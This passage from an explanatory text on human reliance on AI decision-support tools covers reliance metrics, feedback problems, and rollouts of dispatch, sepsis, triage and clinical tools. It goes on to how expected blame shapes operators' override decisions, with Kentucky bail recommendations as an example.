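This still counts good and bad switches together, and both fractions treat following advice as all or nothing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medicine to give. With one type of display, they responded to poor advice by choosing treatments close to those recommended, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. An agreement rate would count these choices as overrides, although the advice had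 probably influenced them.

### Schemmer's two reliance ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate correct switching from incorrect switching. They use only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of right advice that people switch to after a wrong first answer:

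$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

The rate of incorrect switching is 1 − RSR.

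Suppose Ana and Beth had each written down an answer before seeing the tool's advice, and had disagreed with the tool in all 100 cases. The tool was right in 80 cases and the operator in the other 20. An override means keeping the first answer. Ana switched to right advice in 72 of 80 cases and kept a right answer in 2 of 20, so her RAIR is 90% and her RSR is 10%. Beth's are 100% and 50%.

Neither ratio means much alone, because an operator who never switches has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%. If an operator switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, her two ratios add up to 100%, as Ana's do. The sum is higher only if she switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

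Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI's advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, which means people switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. They seem mainly to have been reluctant to switch, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

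When the AI highlighted the words its advice was based on, RAIR rose to 38.9%, an increase of borderline statistical significance, while RSR barely changed. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the improvement would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

People can make better decisions overall without getting better at recognising an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain seems to have come from people following the AI more often, which helps if it is usually right.

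### Separating two kinds of loss

Beth's RSR of 50% means that she accepted half of the tool's errors, but it does not show whether anyone could have caught them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. She knows how likely the tool and the operator's first judgement are to be right in each kind of case, though not the right answer itself, and follows whichever gives the better expected result.

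The framework uses four average scores, which can count a missed emergency as worse than a false response:

- *R*₀ is the score from always following the tool or always following the operator's first judgement, whichever is better.
- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- *R*ₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score if she has to follow the tool exactly as often as the operator did when the two disagreed.
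- *B* is the operator's actual score.

The two losses are then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A loss of 1 equals the full improvement an ideal decision-maker could make over the tool or the operator, whichever performs better.

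Suppose the evidence in the example is good enough to reveal all 20 of the tool's errors. Then *R* is 100, *R*₀ is 80, and *R*ₘ is 90 for both operators.

| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers | 74 | 90 |
| RAIR | 90% | 100% |
| RSR | 10% | 50% |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0 |

Both would gain from overriding the tool more often, but only if they did so when it was wrong. Ana first has to learn to recognise its errors, because overriding more often at random would make her results worse.

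If the evidence reveals only ten of the errors and the other ten look exactly like correct advice, *R* falls to 90. Beth then has no loss of either kind, although her RSR is still 50%.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school admission questions from Bansal's experiment on AI explanations. People had followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a general warning to trust it less would probably not have helped much. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker barely outperformed the AI alone. An emergency service with a tool like that would gain little from training operators to override it.

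The ideal score is hard to calculate for emergency calls because no two are identical. If analysts treat every call as unique, the ideal decision-maker seems to know every answer, so they have to group calls by a few features, such as whether the caller is beside the patient. Those features may leave out something the dispatcher noticed.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used Schemmer's approach, and ten used an older one that treats any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

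The choice of approach affects the results when an operator and a tool make the same mistake. If a dispatcher and her software both miss a cardiac arrest, the older approach counts the miss as over-reliance, while Schemmer's leaves it out. This could change a dispatch centre's figures considerably, because dispatchers and software often miss the same arrests.

Of the 22 studies, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 20 recorded participants' decisions before showing them the advice. Most metrics also assume a known right answer. Emergency services seldom record what an operator decided before seeing the advice, and they may never learn the right answer.

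### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

Suppose a sepsis tool flags a patient, a nurse gets him treated early, and he recovers without organ damage. His record may look just like that of a patient who was never in danger. The hospital might then count the alert as false and conclude that the nurse was wrong to follow it.

This can completely hide good judgement. For example, a nurse might follow 60 alerts and override 40, and treatment might prevent two thirds of the expected deteriorations.

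| | Alerts followed | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 |
| Would have deteriorated without treatment | 24 (40%) | 6 (15%) |
| Did deteriorate | 8 (13%) | 6 (15%) |

The nurse was good at telling which patients were in danger, but the hospital sees only the bottom row, where the patients she left untreated did slightly worse. The tool also looks less accurate than it is, because only 14 of its alerts appear correct instead of 30. Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh described this effect on apparent accuracy in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019).

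Acting on a warning can change the outcome used to judge whether the warning was correct. This problem is small for cardiac arrest, because the patient's heart has usually stopped before the warning appears. It is much larger when a tool predicts a future event. If police visit a home because a tool predicts violence and none follows, no one can tell from that case whether the visit prevented violence or the prediction was wrong.

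A decision can also leave the outcome unrecorded, as when a dispatcher overrides a warning and sends no crew. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. Their example was bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would offend on release only if the judge releases him.

### Blinded review, silent alerts and randomised display

Experts can review a sample of cases without knowing the tool's output, the operator's decision or the outcome. They judge which action was right given the evidence at the time, so a successful treatment does not count against the person who gave it. The sample should include followed alerts, overridden alerts and cases without an alert. For a dispatch call, reviewers should hear the recording only up to the moment of the warning, since the dispatcher's later questions might reveal that the tool gave one.

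Reviewers can make the same mistakes as operators, such as treating a caller's report of gasping as a sign of normal breathing. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers judge 40 of 50 overrides to be right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem across a service, but a complaint about one operator's decision needs a separate review.

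A service can also run the tool silently, recording alerts without showing them. Because the alerts cannot change what happens to patients, the service gets a fairer estimate of their accuracy. Some distortion remains, because staff will still treat some of the flagged patients on their own judgement. A silent run also shows what operators do without the tool, but not how they would respond to it. Once a service has good evidence that a tool helps patients, hiding its alerts becomes hard to justify.

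With randomised display, the service shows a random selection of alerts and hides the rest, as the Copenhagen trial did. Suppose dispatchers send a full response to 80% of true emergencies when the alert is hidden and 88% when it is shown. For false alarms, the figures are 30% and 45%. Showing the alert then improves 8 in 100 decisions on true emergencies and worsens 15 in 100 on false alarms. These are net effects for the whole group, and measuring them doesn't require anyone to record a first decision.

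If treatment can prevent the emergency, the service should compare patient outcomes, such as deaths, between cases with visible and hidden alerts instead of sorting alerts into true and false. Randomised display also has practical limits, because operators may apply what they learn from visible alerts to cases with hidden ones, and a small service may need years to collect enough cases.

### What a service could compute each month

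A service can measure much of this from its own logs if the logs link each alert to the operator's decision and the patient's outcome. The table shows invented data for one month at a dispatch centre, with about as many cardiac arrest warnings as Copenhagen had and the same accuracy.

| | Correct warnings | False warnings | All warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 53 | 175 | 228 |
| Overridden | 6 | 98 | 104 |
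| All | 59 | 273 | 332 |

The dispatchers followed 69% of the warnings, but that figure alone is little evidence of whether they relied on the tool appropriately. They followed 90% of the correct warnings and 64% of the false ones. This gap of 26 percentage points shows that they could partly tell correct warnings from false ones. Ana's gap would be zero and Beth's 50 points. The gap does not measure how much the warnings influenced the dispatchers, who would have recognised many of the arrests anyway.

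If the service has only monthly totals, it can still work out how many overrides were right, using equations from Schoeffer and colleagues:

$$\text{right overrides} = \frac{\text{right decisions} - \text{correct warnings} + \text{overrides}}{2} = \frac{151-59+104}{2} = 98$$

Of the 104 warnings that dispatchers overrode, 98 were false and six were real cardiac arrests, so 94% of the overrides were right. That figure should be compared with 82%, the share of all warnings that were false, because a dispatcher who overrode at random would be right that often. The service also has to weigh the two kinds of error. If a missed arrest is as bad as 28 false responses, the six missed arrests did as much harm as 168 false responses, while the overrides avoided only 98. With that weighting, dispatchers would have done better to follow every warning.

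The service should repeat the calculation separately for different kinds of calls, because overrides may be worthwhile in some and harmful in others. It should also count the cardiac arrests for which the tool gave no warning and work out what share of them dispatchers recognised. If that share falls after the tool is introduced, dispatchers may be relying too much on the tool to warn them. If some patients' outcomes are unknown, the service can calculate the results twice, first assuming that all of those patients were in arrest and then that none were.

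One month of data is too little to settle whether dispatchers should override less. If they had missed three arrests instead of six, which could easily happen by chance, the overrides would have done more good than harm. The service should therefore combine several months of data before it changes its instructions. It should not use these figures to rank individual dispatchers, since with only six missed arrests across a whole centre, most dispatchers would have none.

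## Introducing a tool into emergency work

At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using a computer to choose which ambulance to send to emergencies across the whole city. By the next afternoon, the service had gone back to a partly manual method. Control-room staff and ambulance crews had distrusted the system for months because they had seen it go wrong, but managers launched it anyway. In Lee and See's terms, the staff and crews' trust was fairly well calibrated.

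### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

London's call-takers had written the details of each emergency on a paper form, which a conveyor belt carried to the colleagues who chose an ambulance. A new computer system tracked every vehicle and proposed the nearest one available. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), staff had used parts of it since January 1992, with paper copies as a backup, and could override its proposals. On 26 October managers removed the paper copies, moved staff to unfamiliar positions and had them use only the ambulances the computer proposed.

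The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio black spots and crews who pressed the wrong buttons under pressure made this impossible, and the new arrangements made it very hard for staff to correct errors. The computer sent several ambulances to some incidents and failed to send the nearest one to others. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and error messages piled up faster than staff could clear them. At the worst point, callers waited about ten minutes on average for someone to answer. Yet the service carried fewer emergency patients on each of those two days than on an average day that October.

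The inquiry found that staff "expected [the system] to fail rather than willing it to succeed", although everyone it consulted supported computerised dispatch in principle. Staff had seen screens freeze, and the software had failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. On the day of the launch, 81 reported faults were still open, and the service itself had put two of them in a category that ruled out live use. If managers had persuaded staff to trust the system, staff would have had less reason to look for its mistakes. The inquiry thought the system would probably have failed even if managers and staff had had excellent relations.

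Staff did much of their training well before the original launch date of January 1992, so they had forgotten some of it by October. Control-room staff and crews also trained separately, and neither group fully understood how its work affected the other's.

Managers allowed about six months for the project, but minutes of a project meeting in June 1991 recorded that such projects usually took about 18. Managers chose to introduce the whole system at once because they thought nothing else would improve response times enough. After missing the January deadline, they introduced it in parts, without waiting for each part to work reliably before adding the next. Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) summarises a radio interview in which Page, who led the inquiry, criticised managers for not listening to staff.

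The inquiry recommended that London introduce its next system in steps, and that staff have "total, demonstrable, confidence" in its reliability. That standard is reasonable for a system that records where ambulances are, but it would be wrong for cardiac arrest software, because dispatchers should expect most of its warnings to be false.

### Choosing the problem with operators

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina involved its staff much earlier. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital developed Sepsis Watch, software that estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Clinicians proposed the project in 2015, and it went live in November 2018. Previous alerts at the hospital had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes, so the team began by asking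 where care was going wrong and who should receive the alerts.

In the six months before a final test of Sepsis Watch, 1,377 patients developed sepsis in the emergency department. Staff took blood cultures from 90% of them within three hours, which suggests that someone usually suspected an infection. But they gave antibiotics to only 62% in that time, and completed all three recommended steps for 51%. Detecting sepsis would have solved only part of the problem, so Sepsis Watch also tracks whether patients have received each step of treatment.

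Operators who help choose the problem can say which cases they find difficult and which they already handle well. This matters for calibration because an accurate tool may still add nothing to what an operator knows. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven emergency doctors about Sepsis Watch. Three of the nurses but only one of the doctors had helped develop it. The nurses thought it was accurate, but the doctors trusted it less, said they were already good at recognising sepsis, and thought it would be more useful to trainees and smaller hospitals.

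People may also become too fond of a tool they helped to build, and Sandhu and colleagues warn that this could have made their interviews more favourable. Mirugwe attributes much of the success of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, to clinicians' part in its design, but acknowledges that TREWS also differed from the Epic Sepsis Model in its training data and institutional support.

### Local data and silent running

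A tool's accuracy elsewhere is a weak guide to its accuracy in a new service. Mirugwe describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to 60 to 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer images. The Epic Sepsis Model's results in Michigan were also disappointing. In Wales, Sujan and colleagues planned to assess cardiac arrest software that would need to understand both Welsh and English, but there may be too few emergency calls in Welsh to train it properly.

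Testing on past local calls can reveal such problems, but past data are often tidier than live data, so the next step is a silent run on live cases. At Duke, this lasted three months. The team fixed differences in data formats and set the alert thresholds, aiming for no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, which it considered manageable for one nurse. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, with instructions to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help.

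How long a silent run should last depends mostly on how often the tool gives alerts. If it gives *n* alerts and a share *p* are correct, the margin of error for its positive predictive value is roughly

$$\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 332 warnings a month, as in the earlier example, and 17.8% of them correct, the margin of error after one month is about 4 percentage points. A small centre with 30 warnings a month would have a margin of 14 points after one month and 8 after three. It might do better to pool its results with those of a neighbouring centre that takes similar calls.

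A silent run also gives operators a better starting estimate of the tool's accuracy. In the earlier example of the hot stove effect, about a quarter of new operators gave up on a tool after four false warnings in a row, although 30% of its warnings were correct and 20% would have been enough to justify following them. Suppose a new operator starts with the silent run's figure of 30% and gives it as much weight as 100 warnings of her own. Four false warnings would then lower her estimate only to 30/104, or 28.8%, and it would take 50 in a row to lower it to 20%. She will give the figure that much weight only if she believes it, so the service should show operators how it calculated the figure.

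### Training that includes the tool's failures

Training can show operators that a tool makes mistakes before they find out on a real call. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant with help from an automated aid. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced its failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

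In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A dispatcher who has practised rejecting false warnings may therefore still miss a cardiac arrest when the software gives no warning. A service could also train dispatchers with recordings of arrests that the software missed during its silent run, asking them to recognise each arrest without a warning. This seems sensible, but neither experiment tested it.

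Training with failures can also mislead operators about how often those failures happen. If half the warnings in a training session are false, a dispatcher may expect half to be false at work, when the real share is more than four in five. But missed arrests are so rare that trainees might not see one in a session with realistic error rates. Instructors should show examples of each kind of error and separately tell trainees how common it is.

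At Duke, nurses practised on a test version of Sepsis Watch with invented patients. Sandhu and colleagues report that staff also saw overall accuracy figures and cases in which the model had detected sepsis hours before the clinical diagnosis. They do not describe any training on cases it had missed. Doctors found these themselves, and one said that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to produce a call within the hour, whether or not sepsis was a serious concern. The model uses some of the staff's actions as evidence, so the doctor may have been right that the call often added nothing new. Training could have explained this at the start. Blomberg and colleagues also thought training was too limited in Copenhagen.

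### Starting small, and the Sepsis Watch nurse

Duke started using Sepsis Watch in one emergency department with about 200 visits a day, and extended it to two smaller hospitals seven months later. It assigned nurses on its rapid response team, who normally help with deteriorating patients around the hospital, to monitor the tool instead of having it alert every doctor. One nurse per 12-hour shift monitored the department on a tablet. When a patient met the criteria for sepsis or had a high risk score, the nurse read the patient's record and phoned the emergency doctor. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then checked that the treatment went ahead.

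This arrangement probably helped the nurses calibrate their trust. On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and seven more were at high risk, so a nurse saw about ten flagged patients per shift. If Duke had sent the alerts to the doctors instead, each doctor would have gained experience much more slowly. The doctors saw only what a nurse passed on, so they were learning about the combined judgment of the nurse and the software.

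Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that phone calls got their attention when an automatic alert might not have, but also interrupted their work. Nurses learned to group patients into one call and to avoid calling during shift changes. Some waited for more test results because they did not feel confident calling with so little information, which used up some of the time the early warning gave them. They were also reluctant to press doctors who disagreed, and one said, "I don't try to argue with them."

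Starting small lets a service change such details before many people depend on them. Duke's nurses at first phoned a senior nurse, who was supposed to pass on unfinished tasks, but the team soon had them phone the patient's bedside nurse instead. But the first people to try a tool may be unusually favourable to it. Duke's first user had helped design the system, and London began one of its trials with the crews that seemed most supportive. To learn how its sceptics will react, a service has to include some of them among the early users.

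Operators also need to know whom to ask about the tool. At Duke, doctors and nurses who had worked on Sepsis Watch promoted it to their colleagues, while its statisticians had little contact with frontline staff in the four weeks before launch. Colleagues are easier to approach but may not have the answers. When doctors asked nurses why a patient had a high score, the nurses could not tell them because the model gives no reasons. A named colleague who can find out whether a strange alert was a known fault, and who will admit it when nobody knows, would help operators calibrate their trust.

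Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. A small ambulance service could not spare that many hours, although one that buys a finished tool would not have to develop its own.

### Returning outcomes to operators

Duke sent nurses weekly reports on how many patients Sepsis Watch had flagged and how many had received each step of treatment on time. Staff could see from these figures whether care was improving, but not how often the alerts were right. Several doctors asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the software had detected. That feedback would be useful, but a doctor who heard only about those cases would come to trust the software too much. The hospital would also need to report the cases that doctors recognised and the software missed, along with its false alarms.

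Operators may not notice a pattern in their own decisions until someone shows it to them. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a Danish system that lets dispatchers alert trained volunteers near a suspected cardiac arrest. It is not an AI tool. In the Copenhagen region, dispatchers alerted volunteers in 2,486 of 4,320 eligible cases, or 57%. Among patients over 80, they did so for 59.3% of men and 45.5% of women, a difference that surprised them. Researchers discussed the findings with the dispatchers, and the service made the button for alerting volunteers easier to reach. The researchers say dispatchers have used the system more since then, but Hildebrandt gives no figure, and the easier button may explain some of the increase.

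### Deciding when to withdraw the tool

A service should state before launch what would make it withdraw the tool. Otherwise, managers who have spent years on the project may explain away each new problem, as London's did when they attributed faults to crews deliberately misusing the equipment. Operators can also take the tool's continued use as evidence that it has not met the conditions for withdrawal, provided the service checks.

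A rule for suspending the software has to allow for chance. Suppose a service decides to suspend its cardiac arrest software if no more than 10% of a month's warnings are correct, and the true long-run figure is 17.8%. A centre with 332 warnings a month would almost never fall to 10% by chance, but a centre with 30 would do so in about one month in five. The smaller centre should wait for several months of data, unless the fault is obvious or dangerous.

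To withdraw a tool, a service also needs another method that staff can use. London could return to a partly manual method on 27 October because staff could still print the details of each call. On 4 November a programming error brought that system down too, and the standby computer did not take over because no one had properly tested it with the printers. Staff then had to do everything on paper and by phone. If operators have used a tool for years, the service should have them practise working without it before they have to.

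### Outcomes at Johns Hopkins, Duke and Yale

The largest study of patients' outcomes after one of these rollouts, from Johns Hopkins, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used TREWS (Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues, *Prospective, Multi-site Study of Patient Outcomes*, 2022). It analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. This 18.7% relative reduction implies a risk of about 14.3% instead of 17.6%.

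Adoption was also high, since clinicians evaluated most alerts. A companion study found that clinicians ordered antibiotics for patients with sepsis 1.85 hours sooner when they had confirmed the alert promptly. Clinicians who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were more likely to respond to the next one, perhaps because experience had increased their trust, or because those more willing to use the tool had responded from the start.

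Mirugwe calls the outcome study a trial, but no one randomly assigned patients or hospitals. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts quickly when the sepsis was easy to recognise, or when they were less busy and could give better care in general. Adjusting for severity removes only the differences that appear in the records. The study also compared prompt and slow responses at hospitals that all had TREWS, so it cannot show how many of these patients would have died without the system. A randomised trial that introduced TREWS at different hospitals at different times would have been better evidence.

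Duke's evidence is more limited. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped develop Sepsis Watch, says that the share of patients who receive the recommended sepsis care within three hours has doubled since the launch. This must be a different measure from the 51% in the hospital's earlier figures, since doubling 51% would exceed 100%. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* studied another model in two emergency departments. It found that the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and completion of recommended care rose by 5.0 points. The study compared patients before and after the launch, so other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

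*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* examines an AI triage tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced at different times between 2021 and 2023. The analysis covers 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after each launch. Nurses kept the final decision about how urgent each patient was. The share of patients they assigned to the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% before the launch to 35.4% after it. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space.

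The number of patients at the two most urgent levels hardly changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, even though the total number of patients rose. Nurses may have become better at recognising mild cases, or they may have begun to underestimate some serious ones. The efficiency figures alone cannot show which happened, because nurses who accepted every recommendation without thinking could also have shortened visits. To find out, a hospital would need to check how patients fared when nurses followed the tool and when they overrode it. The analysis is mainly economic, and its listed affiliations include the diagnostics company Danaher.

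### Rollout support at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) offers rare evidence of what support for users adds once a tool is already running. The study compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. AI Consult used an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at, though she could keep her original decision. OpenAI worked with Penda on the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

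Making the tool available changed little at first. Among clinicians with AI Consult, about 35 to 40% of visits that had raised a red signal ended with the problem unresolved, as rated by the model, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the signals. Penda then began active support, in which experienced colleagues helped clinicians use the tool, managers gave them feedback on their use, and the clinics recognised those who used it well. The unresolved share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

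The comparison group makes it unlikely that a change in patients caused the fall, but clinicians might have got used to the tool even without support. Penda also introduced all the support at once, so the effect of each part is unknown. And because the model's output determined whether a problem counted as resolved, the measure partly records how often clinicians followed the model's advice.

Better evidence came from independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits. They found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards. The results may not apply to a dispatcher who has only seconds to reconsider a decision, because a primary care clinician usually has minutes.

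### Which steps researchers have tested separately

Failure training has some experimental support, mostly from laboratory simulations. Feedback and encouragement from respected colleagues have much more, though it comes from ordinary medicine and not from AI tools. *Audit and Feedback* (Ivers et al., 2012) reviewed 140 randomised trials in which health workers received summaries of their performance. Workers who received them typically did what the researchers wanted 4.3 percentage points more often. *Local Opinion Leaders* (Flodgren et al., 2019) reviewed 24 trials in which influential colleagues encouraged good practice, and found a typical rise of 10.8 points. Both effects varied widely.

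A service need not wait for a trial before adopting local testing and silent running, because both can reveal that a tool is inaccurate. The studies above do not show whether telling operators the results improves their calibration. The case for involving operators in choosing the problem, starting small and setting a withdrawal rule rests mainly on experience, including London's. Successful rollouts usually combine several steps, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found studies of deployed models too varied to pool their results.

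### When a rollout becomes persuasion

The trials of feedback and influential colleagues measured compliance with a practice that researchers already believed was right. A tool's alerts are often wrong, so the same methods could make operators follow the alerts more often without helping them recognise errors. Duke's governance committee listed promoting use of Sepsis Watch among its main goals. In all its communications, the team avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and described the software as a tool to support staff. This wording may have reassured doctors that they were still in charge, but it left out the software's use of artificial intelligence, which some might have wanted to consider.

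Sandhu and colleagues say that services should optimise trust instead of maximising it, so that clinicians stay somewhat sceptical. A service can check whether a rollout has optimised or maximised trust by looking at correct and false warnings separately. The table uses the dispatch centre from the previous section and adds two invented results.

| | Before the rollout | After persuasion | After better calibration |
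|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings followed | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| False warnings followed | 64% | 85% | 55% |
| All warnings followed | 69% | 87% | 62% |

A manager who counted only how often dispatchers followed the tool would prefer the second column, although the third is better for patients and crews. In this example, persuasion leads dispatchers to respond fully to about three more arrests and 57 more false alarms a month, which is worthwhile if a missed arrest is as bad as 28 false responses. But a service that wants dispatchers to follow nearly every warning can instead instruct them to do so, explain the reason, and tell them how many of the warnings will be false.

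What a service tells staff during a rollout also indicates its purpose. A service that wants calibrated trust will praise well-founded overrides as readily as well-timed responses, and will tell operators about the tool's errors before they discover them. If it rewards operators for agreeing with the tool, as a scheme based on Penda's red signals could, it can expect them to agree even when the tool is wrong.

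Operators may feel pressure to follow a tool's advice even if no one intends it. One nurse recalled that when Sepsis Watch began, doctors worried that patients could sue them if they decided against treatment and sepsis followed. Training that encourages doctors to use their own judgment is unlikely to persuade them if they expect to be punished for it.

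## How blame for errors changes what operators do

An operator can know exactly how reliable her tool is and still decide badly, because she also has to think about what will happen to her if she is wrong. If a dispatcher's managers punish missed cardiac arrests and never mention wasted ambulances, she will follow warnings she has good reason to think are false. She will ignore warnings she should follow if her managers instead count every wasted ambulance and seldom hear about a missed arrest. In both cases her trust in the tool may be perfectly calibrated, so a better display or more training would not help much.

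### A threshold based on blame

The decision threshold weighs the harm of a missed arrest against the harm of a wasted response. An operator who thinks only of her own position would weigh blame instead. Let *b* be the blame she expects for sending a full response to a false alarm, and *B* the blame she expects for overriding a warning that turns out to be correct. She follows the warning when

$$p > \frac{b}{b+B}$$

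Suppose, as before, that her service considers a missed arrest as bad as 28 false responses, and so wants her to act when the probability of an arrest is above 3.4%. If she expects 100 times as much blame for a missed arrest as for a false response, her own threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. When the caller's account of slow, regular breathing has lowered the probability to 2.1%, she still sends the crew, although by the service's threshold she should override the warning. If she expects only four times as much blame, her threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and she ignores an ordinary Copenhagen warning, which is correct 17.8% of the time. These ratios are illustrative, not measured.

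At this service, too little blame for missed arrests does much more harm than too much. Overriding 100 ordinary warnings does as much net harm as more than 400 false responses, compared with about 39 for following the warning in 100 calls at 2.1%.

A dispatcher who thought only about blame would keep the same threshold if every penalty were reduced by the same proportion, because that threshold depends on the ratio of *B* to *b*. But most dispatchers also care about patients. The less blame they expect overall, the more they base their decisions on the harm to patients, and the closer their threshold comes to the one the service wants.

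A service can distort the ratio without meaning to. Even if managers treat each missed arrest they learn of as exactly 28 times as serious as a wasted response, the blame an operator expects also depends on how often managers learn of each kind of error.

| Missed arrests that managers notice | Wasted responses that managers notice | Expected blame ratio | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
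| All | All | 28 | 3.4% |
| All | 28% | 100 | 1.0% |
| One in seven | All | 4 | 20% |

The middle row might describe a service where every death leads to a review but crews seldom complain about a wasted trip. The bottom row might describe one that counts ambulance use every week but rarely learns what happened to patients.

Blame may also depend on what the tool displayed. Suppose a dispatcher expects 100 units of blame for missing an arrest after a warning, ten for missing one without a warning, and one for a wasted response. Her threshold for sending a full response is then about 1% when there is a warning and about 9% when there is none. If everything she knows puts the probability of an arrest between those two figures, she sends a full response when the tool gives a warning and does not when it gives none. An observer would see her follow the tool almost every time and might conclude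 that she trusted it too much.

### Recommendations as cover for judges

The best evidence that people use a tool's advice to protect themselves from blame comes from American courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky. Soon after an arrest there, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Officers scored each defendant with a checklist and could tell the judge whether the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change, so a judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

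The recommendation should have made no difference if judges used the tool only to predict what defendants would do. But if they also wanted to avoid blame, it should have made them more lenient, because a judge whose decision went wrong could point out that the legislature had recommended it. In Albright's model, as in the formula above, the decision-maker compares how much each of two mistakes would harm them personally, and a recommendation reduces the harm from a mistake that agrees with it.

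Judges became more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. The law also required officers to report the risk level in every case, which may explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors, even though judges hardly needed the tool to recognise these defendants as low risk.

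The study covers about 131,000 cases and is good evidence that a recommendation changes decisions apart from any information it carries, but it is weaker evidence of why. Albright did not measure blame, and she says only that the results are consistent with judges feeling less liable. Judges may also have taken the law as a statement of how lenient they should be, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

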